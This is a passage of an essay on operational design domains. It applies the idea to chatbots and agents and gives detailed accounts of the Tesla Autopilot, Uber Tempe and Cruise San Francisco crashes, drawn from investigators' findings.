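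The attributes are easy to list. They might include the language, the length of the conversation, the subject, the user's age and the tools the model can use. Microsoft capped the number of turns in a Bing Chat conversation, a limit that software could enforce perfectly by counting. Subjects are much harder to restrict, because deciding whether a conversation has turned into medical advice takes judgement. The developer needs a second model to detect the change, and that model can also fail on untested inputs. Microsoft banned certain topics in Zo, but the ban failed.

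*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adapts the whole scheme to agents. A monitor estimates the state of the world and checks whether it lies within the ODD. If not, the system blocks the plan and moves to a minimal risk condition or hands over to a person. The domain covers what the agent is allowed to do as well as what it is able to do. For instance, a robot might be able to cross a busy hospital corridor, but hospital rules might forbid it at certain hours. The guarantees hold only if the monitor's estimate is right, so an input that causes a wrong estimate also defeats the safeguard.

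A narrow agent is easier to confine. If a company builds one to book meeting rooms and gives it access only to the calendar, the agent can't delete the payroll, whatever anybody writes to it. Its inputs are still unrestricted, because a calendar entry can contain any text, including instructions meant to mislead the agent. Limiting an agent's tools reduces the damage it can do when it fails, but does not necessarily make it fail less often.

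A list of permitted tools is weak protection for general-purpose agents. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes these from agents built for one domain, and classes command-line agents such as Claude Code as general-purpose because they can edit files, run commands and use the internet. A list that includes a command line rules out very little unless the developer also restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach.

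The main objection is that people pay for open-ended use. Snover writes in *Chatbots* that the goal of a general-purpose chatbot is to answer whatever the user asks, which he calls "an infinite goal". On this view, a developer who writes a strict ODD for a chatbot has made a different and less useful product. Drive Pilot's sales history gives the objection some support, since the system apparently worked within its domain but too few people wanted it.

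The objection is weaker for products built on a general model. An airline can restrict its chatbot to bookings and luggage with little loss to its customers, and can test that domain far more thoroughly than the model's developer could test everything. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would give developers a legal reason to narrow the model itself, because its definition of a frontier AI model excludes models "designed and deployed exclusively for a single, well-defined task" in a constrained environment. The airline's chatbot would probably not qualify if it ran on a general model, because the exemption depends on the model's design as well as its use.

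A chatbot or agent with an ODD would also need a safe state to return to. Ending the conversation is harmless if the user wanted a recipe, but could be dangerous if they just mentioned suicide. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in worse condition than if it had never started, so its developer has to plan how it will undo the work or hand it to someone who can finish it.

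## Tesla Autopilot: crossing trailers and parked emergency vehicles

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. It combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. Mercedes built Drive Pilot so that it would not switch on outside its operational design domain, whereas Tesla mostly described Autopilot's domain in the owner's manual and relied on drivers to stay within it. In the eight years after the release, Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly drove into lorry trailers crossing the road and emergency vehicles parked on it, often when the driver had several seconds to see them.

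Two US agencies investigated the crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but cannot enforce them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can require a recall, which may be only a software update. The agencies disagreed about the first of these deaths, and NHTSA did not reach a view close to the NTSB's until 2024.

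### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Model S east on a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, when a lorry coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath it, which tore off the roof and killed him. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the sun was behind him.

According to the NTSB, the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. NHTSA's reconstruction showed that Brown had at least seven seconds to see the truck. A car at 74 mph covers about 230 metres in seven seconds, and an alert driver can stop it in roughly half that distance. Brown did not brake or steer. His last recorded action, almost two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit.

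Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel on seven occasions, for a total of 25 seconds. It also displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, so he was probably touching the wheel to clear the warning and then letting go. The longest stretch without a detected touch lasted nearly six minutes.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the system allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods and to use it in ways that Tesla warned against.

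### Why the car missed a trailer

Nothing in the car's data suggests that it ever detected the lorry. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of the agency's first Autopilot investigation, explains why. Automatic emergency braking required both the camera and the radar to detect an obstacle. The camera used a chip from the supplier Mobileye, whose software classified vehicles by comparing them with a large collection of pictures of vehicle rears, so the side of a trailer did not count as a target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, but a lorry crossing at right angles has almost no speed along the road, much like a bridge or an overhead sign.

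Either problem alone could have prevented the braking. Engineers accept this kind of weakness because a car that brakes hard needlessly, such as for a bridge, may get hit from behind. Tesla drivers complained about sudden braking with nothing ahead. NHTSA closed an investigation into those complaints in July 2026 after judging the hazard to be low.

Mobileye said soon after the crash that emergency braking systems at the time were designed to avoid rear-end collisions, not to respond to a vehicle crossing from the side. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none had designed a system to brake for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle that crossed or turned in front of it. An industry research project had reported in 2011 that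 a crossing target "is usually recognized very late or not at all prior to impact".

The industry had already listed the crossing trailer as an input, tested systems on it and seen them fail. Tesla dealt with it by telling drivers to use Autopilot on suitable roads and keep watching.

Even a driver who had read the whole manual could reasonably have been unsure whether the instruction ruled out the road at Williston. One passage in the manual limited Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads", while another specified highways that vehicles can enter and leave only by ramps. Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings. The Williston highway had a wide median but also ordinary junctions, so it fit the description Tesla gave NHTSA but not the manual's passage about ramps. The car's software classed it as a "preferred" road and would have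 allowed Autopilot to drive at up to 90 mph.

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might get distracted or fall asleep, and the agency accepted that their safeguards dealt with the risk. It described distractions of more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable". The investigation covered 43,781 cars. By the end of 2023 more than two million Teslas had Autopilot, about 46 times as many, and in a fleet of that size, lapses that are uncommon for any one driver happen often.

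NHTSA also calculated that the rate of crashes per mile in which an airbag deployed fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. I would not put much weight on that figure, because it covered all miles driven after the installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had been driven before it.

### Delray Beach, 2019

In September 2016 Tesla reduced the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel. At highway speeds, the first warning appeared after two or three minutes instead of up to five. Drivers who needed three rounds of alerts lost Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. Tesla also improved automatic braking.

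On 1 March 2019 a Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The impact again tore off the car's roof, and it killed the driver, Jeremy Banner. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives the car's speed as 69 mph. The lorry was crossing from a farm's access road at about 11 mph, and its driver had slowed at the stop sign without stopping. Neither Banner nor the car braked.

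Banner had switched on Autopilot only 10 seconds before the crash, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for the last eight (Consumer Reports). Under the 2016 rules, he would not have received a warning for another couple of minutes. A European regulation that the NTSB had cited as a stricter alternative required a first warning after 15 seconds, which would also have been too late. Tesla's fix suited a driver like Brown, who ignored the wheel for minutes at a time, but not a driver who missed a lorry during a much shorter lapse, as Banner did.

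The second crash also suggests that the problem went beyond one supplier's image collection, because Tesla had by then replaced Mobileye's chip with its own system. In July 2023, another Tesla, a new Model Y, struck the side of a turning tractor-trailer on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) classifies the crash as one that an attentive driver had time to avoid.

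The NTSB explained the Delray Beach crash much as it had explained the one in Williston, but it also blamed Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA for not developing a way to check that carmakers set such limits. All three highways had cross traffic. If Autopilot had worked only on highways that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, it would have been off each time, and the drivers would at least have known that they had to steer.

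### Parked emergency vehicles

Restricting Autopilot to such roads would not have prevented the crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, such as police cars and fire engines attending an earlier accident. By June 2022 it had counted 16 such crashes, including some into trucks that protect road crews, with 15 injuries and one death. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) notes that all of them happened on controlled-access highways, where Tesla recommended using Autopilot.

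Cruise control that relies on radar has trouble with stationary vehicles because the radar can't easily distinguish them from road signs, barriers and bridges. It measures the distance to an object and how quickly that distance is shrinking, and a car doing 70 mph closes on all of these at 70 mph. Automotive radars of that period were also poor at judging an object's height and exact lane from far away. Designers therefore made the software discount most stationary objects. The camera can make up for this if it recognises the obstacle, but a fire engine parked at an angle, at night, with its lights flashing, doesn't look much like the back of a car in traffic.

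The danger is greater when the car is following another vehicle. Suppose a Tesla is following a van at 70 mph with a two-second gap, about 63 metres. The van blocks the view of a stopped fire engine, then swerves into the next lane 50 metres before reaching it. The Tesla is now about 113 metres, or 3.6 seconds, from the fire engine. Its cruise control no longer has a vehicle to follow, and if it discounts the new obstacle, it will hold its speed or even accelerate towards the speed the driver set. Hard braking from 70 mph takes about 61 metres, so the driver has 1.7 seconds to start braking. An attentive driver can probably do that. A driver who looks up after three seconds and brakes at once will still hit the fire engine at about 58 mph. Carmakers knew about this problem, and Volvo warned drivers about it in the manual for the 2016 XC90.

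Still, a van that swerves late can't be the main reason the drivers failed to react, because where NHTSA had video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds. In most of the 16 crashes, the car also detected the obstacle and gave a collision warning just before impact, and in about half the automatic brakes intervened. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact.

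NHTSA had detailed data on eleven of the drivers. All of them had their hands on the wheel, and none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine had received no warning about their attention until the last minute before the crash, and four had received none at all since they last switched Autopilot on. By Tesla's measure, most of these drivers were doing what they should. The car checked for a slight turning force on the wheel, which the weight of a hand can produce. The NTSB had pointed out in 2017 that this is a poor test, because driving is mainly visual and a person can hold the wheel without looking at the road. Cadillac was already introducing a system that tracked the driver's head with a camera.

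Tesla also released a software update in 2021 to improve the detection of emergency lights in the dark. The update might have prevented some of these crashes, but it would not prevent a crash into a broken-down lorry with no flashing lights, which a car can miss for the same reason.

### What 956 crashes had in common

NHTSA widened its investigation beyond emergency scenes and reviewed 956 reported crashes from January 2018 to August 2023. It excluded 489, mainly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not on. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation in April 2024, sorts the remaining 467 crashes into three patterns.

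| Pattern | Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 211 | The car hit a vehicle, person or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or at least to hit more slowly |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The car slid off a wet or otherwise slippery road |
| Steering switched off by accident | 111 | The driver's own movement of the wheel cancelled Autosteer, and the car left its lane or the road |

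The frontal collisions, including those at emergency scenes, killed 14 people. In 109 of them, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In a group of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either never braked or braked only in the last second.

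The 111 crashes after an accidental switch-off did not require an unusual scene. When a driver nudged the wheel, Autosteer resisted and then turned itself off, while the cruise control kept the car moving. If the driver did not notice, nobody was steering. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied most closely, the car crashed within five seconds. Competing systems avoided this problem by letting the driver steer for a moment and then resuming lane-keeping.

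NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak check on drivers' attention with a system that was easy to switch on and that took over a great deal of the driving. It called Tesla an outlier in the industry and thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much. The result, it wrote, was "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", which is a long way from its position in 2017. (Whether misuse is foreseeable also matters in law.)

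The analysis does not establish whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA looked only at crashes, so it could not count the times an attentive driver stepped in or Autopilot prevented an accident. Tesla's own crash statistics do not settle the question either, because they mostly cover crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. But Tesla's cars report crashes automatically, while most competitors wait for customers to complain, so a simple count would make Tesla look worse. NHTSA says it did not rely on such a count.

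### The inattentive driver as a condition of use

The driver's attention is as much a condition of use for a Level 2 system as rain or darkness. A developer who tests only with professionals who watch the road has not tested how the system performs with inattentive drivers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system needs the driver to step in once every 10,000 miles. An attentive driver fails to do so one time in 10,000, and an inattentive driver one time in ten. If drivers are always attentive, the system crashes once in 100 million miles. If they are inattentive for 5% of the miles, it crashes about once in two million miles, roughly fifty times as often, and nearly all the crashes happen during that 5%.

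Now suppose that engineers make the system ten times better, so that it needs help once every 100,000 miles. Drivers notice that it rarely makes mistakes and stop paying attention for half the miles instead of 5%. The crash rate is still about one in two million miles. Real drivers may not react so strongly. A General Motors study that NHTSA cited in 2017 found that drivers with perfect lane-keeping might take long glances away from the road only slightly more often than those with imperfect lane-keeping. The NTSB cited research going back to 1993 on how badly people monitor automation.

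Better detection of trailers and fire engines reduces how often the driver has to intervene. Checking the driver's eyes helps ensure that the driver is ready to do so, and disabling Autopilot on unsuitable roads keeps drivers from relying on it there.

### Tesla's answer on road restrictions

In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards that would limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to Level 2, because the driver decides where it is appropriate to use the system. Tesla argued much the same in its December 2023 recall filing, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). It wrote that the driver "is the operator of the vehicle" and is responsible for its movement, with hands on the wheel at all times.

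This correctly describes how Level 2 works. Brown and Banner had both agreed to keep watching the road, and in both cases a lorry driver had also failed to give way. But these points concern who is to blame, whereas the NTSB was asking what drivers would actually do. By 2019 there was plenty of evidence about that.

Tesla could have imposed the restriction, since its cars already used satellite positioning and map data to classify the road and adjust Autopilot's speed limits and warning times. Maps contain errors, and a system that switched itself off unexpectedly could catch a driver unprepared, so the restriction would have needed careful design. NHTSA did not press the matter for years, and by 2021 it had acted on none of the NTSB's recommendations about Autopilot (Fortune, 2021).

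### Recall 23V-838

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, nearly every car it had built with Autopilot for the US market. Tesla said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, but with extra checks.

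On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the main investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had worked. A second *ODI Resume* (2024) gives the reasons. Cars with the update had already been in 20 crashes of the familiar types, and Tesla had said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA's May letter to Tesla breaks the 20 down into nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental switch-offs. When the agency's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said the letter showed that the recall had done little to solve the problems (Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*).

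The 20 crashes are weaker evidence than they may seem. In the last year of the earlier review, NHTSA had found 216 crashes of these types, or about 18 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall is between four and five a month. The update may have prevented many crashes. It is also possible that most cars did not have it yet for much of the period, or that NHTSA's preliminary search missed some crashes. The test with the covered camera is stronger evidence, though it concerns only one part of the remedy.

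By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update in 98.8% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate is excellent for a recall, but it doesn't show whether drivers now pay more attention. Tesla's first reply to the inquiry might help, but the company asked NHTSA to keep all of it confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

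### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, eight weeks after Banner's death, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV at about 60 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. It combined the two patterns above, a stationary vehicle and a road that Autopilot was not meant for.

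McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control, and he accepted blame. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash and that no car of the time could have prevented it. The families' lawyers argued that Tesla had let Autopilot work on such roads and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

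Tesla said it would appeal and asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026. Like the NTSB in 2017, the jury rejected the idea that a driver's obvious fault clears the manufacturer. Its percentages are not a technical finding, and another jury might have divided the blame differently.

### Full Self-Driving in 2026

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can handle junctions, traffic lights and city streets. Because it is still a Level 2 system and restricting it to motorways would defeat its purpose, the driver's attention is the main protection against its errors.

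Electrek reported in spring 2026 that NHTSA had three investigations of FSD under way. One, into crashes in poor visibility, covered nine incidents, including the death of a pedestrian, and six more that might be related. In March the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. In July it demanded an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Tesla has removed radar from its cars and relies on cameras, which fog and glare affect much more than radar. If the title is accurate, the document may show that some people at the company expected problems.

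Another investigation covers traffic offences, such as running red lights and changing into oncoming lanes. It involves 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people (Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026)). In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light. Red lights are a very common input, so these failures are unlikely to come from a scene that Tesla had not tested. The remaining investigation is about whether Tesla reports crashes properly.

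Individual crashes are hard to interpret from outside. When a Tesla ran into a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, people first suspected the software, but investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). Tesla's data did show that driver assistance was on when a car crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member, but the published record is redacted (Lambert, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, 2026). Hill and Parkinson found the same difficulty with three further crashes in November (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). A report that the system was "engaged" establishes that it was on, but not what the car detected, how long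 the hazard was visible or what the driver was doing, which are the kinds of facts that explained the Williston crash.

Tesla also runs about 1,000 robotaxis, and it can no longer blame a driver for their errors. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that they speed in school zones (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026).

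## Uber 2018 and Cruise 2023: pedestrians where the software did not expect them

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Five and a half years later, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a woman just after another car had hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. Unlike Tesla's Autopilot, the software in both cars was supposed to do all of the driving, although Uber put a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Each car had detected the woman it hit several seconds before the collision.

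### Tempe, second by second

Uber had added its own cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to a Volvo XC90. The car was going 44 mph on a dry road with street lights when its radar first detected the woman, about 350 feet ahead. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's own data to reconstruct what happened next.

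| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
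| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The pause ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The safety driver grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

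The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The label mattered because the software predicted an object's path partly from the goal it assigned to that type of object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally assigned the goal of following the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, because Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing there.

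The software also based its predictions on an object's earlier positions. These could have shown that the woman was walking across the road, but the software discarded them every time it changed her label. Suppose a lidar records someone 8 metres to the left of the car's path and, half a second later, 7.3 metres. She is approaching at 1.4 metres a second and will reach the path in about five seconds. If the label changes between the two measurements, the software has only one position and can't calculate her speed until it records another.

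Even when a label lasted long enough to give her a speed, the software repeatedly predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car. She was walking across the road towards the car's path.

### The delay before braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car not to brake for the first second of an emergency, so that the software could check whether the hazard was real and the safety driver could take over. The car did not alert the driver when this pause began. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to, much as other carmakers worried about braking for bridges. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only make the impact less severe.

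Uber had also capped the car's braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 m/s³. At that rate, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time that remained. Removing the pause but keeping the caps would therefore have lowered the impact speed only modestly.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking had no such pause, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 simulations and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car also gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research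 in Britain tested a standard XC90 on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### The safety driver and Uber's safety culture

Uber relied on the safety driver to make up for these limits. Her phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

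The agency named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine.

Like Tesla with Autopilot, Uber had given a person the job of watching a system that rarely needed help. Each test car originally carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber made the driver's job harder by assigning both tasks to the driver. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year, which should have prompted Uber to check more often. The testing division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety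 manager or formal safety plan.

### Whether Uber could have expected her

A person crossing away from a crosswalk is an ordinary input. Federal crash statistics had shown for years that most pedestrians killed on American roads are hit away from junctions and after dark. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber trained its drivers to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but had not designed the software to handle them.

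Arizona law forbade crossing the road where the Uber car hit a pedestrian in 2018, but a developer is wrong to treat that law as a prediction that nobody will cross there.

In the 18 months before the woman's death, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, none of which involved hitting a pedestrian. But that record reflects how the software, the safety drivers and the pedestrians behaved together. If a jaywalker waited for the car to pass, or an attentive driver braked, the record would not show the software's weakness. The record was also too short to rule out a high death rate. By the rule of three, 50,000 runs without a death show only that deaths are probably rarer than one in 17,000 runs, which would still be an appalling rate.

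Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. It had removed the one-second pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The software could now predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it relabeled the object. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that Uber had planned some of its changes before the crash.

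When Uber replayed the crash data through the new software, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking in time. This tested only the input that had triggered the failure. The best reason to expect improvement on other inputs is that the software now keeps a record of where an object has been regardless of how it classifies the object, which should also help with a wheelchair, a shopping trolley or a loose horse.

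### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had been running robotaxis in San Francisco without anyone at the wheel since 2021. After the crash, it hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how it had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with much of Exponent's blacked out. Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants, but Exponent's findings are unflattering to Cruise.

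At about 9:29 p.m., an empty robotaxi and a Nissan in the lane to its left set off at a green light. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in front of the Nissan, which hit her without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the robotaxi hit her | Event |
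|---|---|
| −38.3 | The robotaxi detects her and correctly labels her a pedestrian |
| −4.8 | Its predictions for her and the Nissan become consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi starts to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in its lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | It starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It stops |
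| +1.83 | It sets off again with her underneath |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest |

The software checked whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would collide with each other. The robotaxi therefore kept its speed for a second after the Nissan hit her and then accelerated slightly.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. It calculated that the robotaxi would have barely avoided her if it had started braking the moment she landed in the lane. That would have required the software to react instantly, so it may be unreasonable to expect the robotaxi to have avoided her, but it could at least have hit her at a lower speed.

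Koopman (2024) is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He points out that the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was still walking through its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. He also thinks any vehicle that sees a car heading for a person a few feet away should treat the situation as dangerous, even if its own path looks clear.

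### How the robotaxi chose to pull over

After a collision, the robotaxi's software estimated how severe it was and chose a way to stop, based partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. It determined the location from tracking data from just before the impact. By then, the woman was so close and so low that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, leaving only one raised leg visible, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although she had hit the front bumper.

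Losing the label "pedestrian" made no difference at this stage because Cruise had programmed the software to treat anything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible person. The robotaxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was after a front impact, but after a side impact it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane, clear of moving traffic.

The Cruise car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on to find a better place to stop, reaching 7.7 mph. The pedestrian's legs were visible to one of its cameras the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them.

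The robotaxi stopped after 20 feet because its software mistook a difference in wheel speed for a failed sensor, according to the software engineer Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. One wheel was turning at a different speed from the others because it was spinning against the pedestrian's leg. Without this error, the robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that she survived.

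The dragging happened because three conditions coincided: a person was under the car, the software had the wrong impact location, and the map was wrong. If either the location or the map had been right, the robotaxi would probably have stayed where it was. Pairwise testing can miss combinations of three conditions, so Cruise might have tested each of these problems and still missed their joint effect.

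### When the safe response does the harm

Pulling over was a more serious failure than the first impact. Another driver had thrown the woman into the robotaxi's path, and the software had less than a second to respond once she landed there. After the robotaxi stopped, there was no such urgency, and nobody else contributed to what it did next, but it waited about a twentieth of a second before driving on. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

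Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, such as a scraped door, because staying in the lane blocks traffic and invites a second crash. Cruise designed the manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, or safe state. But Koopman notes that the term usually means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a *crash*. It doesn't cover the risk to someone the car has already hit, and with the woman under the car, pulling over was about the worst thing it could do.

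A fallback like this is especially hard to get right because it runs when something has already gone wrong. In normal driving, a tracking error may make a robotaxi brake unnecessarily. After a collision, the sensors may be blocked, and the robotaxi chooses its response using the same poor data that contributed to the crash. The Cruise robotaxi used its mistaken estimate of the woman's position to decide whether it was safe to move.

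### Testing what a car does after a crash

Exponent reviewed documents that set out how Cruise intended its cars to respond after a collision, and why. But it did not review Cruise's overall safety systems, and Quinn Emanuel left safety questions to engineers, so the published reports do not establish whether Cruise had ever tested the response with a dummy beneath or against the car.

Ordinary driving could not have tested this situation. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before this crash without injuring a pedestrian. Developers have to stage such cases on a track or in simulation. Uber was already using motorised dummies to train its drivers by 2018, and laying a dummy down in front of a slow-moving car is not much harder.

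A useful test would vary where the person ends up, which parts of the body the sensors can see, and whether the map is correct. It should begin after the impact, so that testers do not have to invent a plausible story about how the person got there. It would also need to record more than whether the car reached the edge of the road, because otherwise a car that pulled over with a dummy underneath would pass.

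### What staying still would cost

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, is unambiguous. He also thinks a brief wait for remote assistance would be justified. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving.

Suppose a hypothetical robotaxi fleet has 1,000 collisions a year on city streets, and in one of them a person ends up under a car that would otherwise drive on. A new rule makes every car stay still after a collision until a remote operator has checked the cameras, which takes a minute on average. The cars then block lanes for 1,000 minutes a year. If another vehicle runs into a stopped robotaxi once in every 5,000 minutes, the rule causes one extra collision every five years, probably a minor one. It also saves one person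 a year from being dragged, if the operators notice the person under the car.

The balance could be very different on a motorway. If the risk of a second collision is a hundred times higher there, 1,000 minutes of waiting would cause 20 extra crashes, at much higher speeds. Pedestrians are also rare on motorways, so the rule would protect fewer of them.

A narrower rule, applied only when the robotaxi had hit something other than a vehicle, would reduce the waiting. If 50 collisions in the example met that condition, the cars would wait for only 50 minutes a year. But this version depends on the software's labels, and Uber's software repeatedly labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

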